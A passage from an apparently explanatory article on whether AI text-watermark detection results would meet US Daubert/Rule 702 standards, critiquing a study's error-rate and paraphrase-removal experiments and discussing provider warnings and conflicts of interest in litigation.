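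The last sentence follows ENFSI's advice to warn readers that new case information may require a new assessment. For example, if police found the suspect's phone the next day and estimated a one-in-ten chance that it had a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text, the upper figure would drop from about 20 to about 7.

### Whether a US court would admit the result

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The decision lists five factors: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and whether it is generally accepted. Some state courts and most other countries use different tests.

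In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) scored three watermarking methods, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text, against these factors. All three passed on testability and peer review but failed on error rate and standards. They passed only partly on acceptance, because researchers use them but forensic laboratories do not.

The experiment behind the error-rate verdict is weak. For each method, Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts from small models and tested them before any changes. The detectors found the watermark in nine, five and six of the 30. But each text was only 50 tokens long, and at that length the square-root model predicts a detection rate of 23% for OpenAI's watermark, even with a more lenient threshold than they used for two of the methods.

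They also had another model paraphrase the texts, and reported that the watermark disappeared in 100 of 100, 41 of 41 and 58 of 59 cases where the detector had found it at first. These are repeated paraphrases of the same nine, five and six texts, so they are much weaker evidence than paraphrases of 200 different texts would be. They found that moving the SynthID-Text threshold by 10% reversed 94% of the verdicts, which is unsurprising because the threshold moved by 0.05 and the scores covered a range of only 0.07.

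Their broader point is stronger and rests partly on a larger study by Liang and colleagues. In that study, one method's detection rate after the same attack was 86% on one model and 33% on another. A judge would therefore want an error rate for text like the exhibit, from the same model, rather than a provider's average.

A laboratory could measure an error rate with matched control samples, so failure on the error-rate factor isn't inevitable. In the ChatGPT case, an examiner might testify that the detector found the mark in 95 of 100 similar texts, and give the uncertainty around that figure. The lack of standards is harder to fix, because no single laboratory can create them. The EU's Code requires providers to measure error rates, but it is not a standard for forensic work.

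Checklists are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Tamim and Khan devised a 60-point score for forensic readiness, and the method that found only five of its 30 watermarks ranked highest. They acknowledge this as a limit of scoring systems.

Rule 702 also requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact. A negative test in the local-model case would fail that requirement even if its error rate had been measured perfectly. The unknown-tool result might fail it too, since a ratio of 1.2 is very weak evidence and a jury could easily take "no watermark" to mean more. If a judge does admit a result, the court still has to decide how much weight to give it. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that a watermark doesn't settle how much weight a court should give to probabilistic detection.

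Anyone relying on a negative result should expect to be cross-examined on the provider's own warnings. Anthropic tells users that a missing mark doesn't rule out AI involvement. Rijo reports that OpenAI says good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

If victims sued an AI company for helping an attacker, the company could present a negative result from its own watermark detector as evidence that its model did not write the protocol. The company would hold the key, run the test and have a strong interest in the result. To check the detector, the court could have an independent laboratory submit the protocol among unlabeled control samples.
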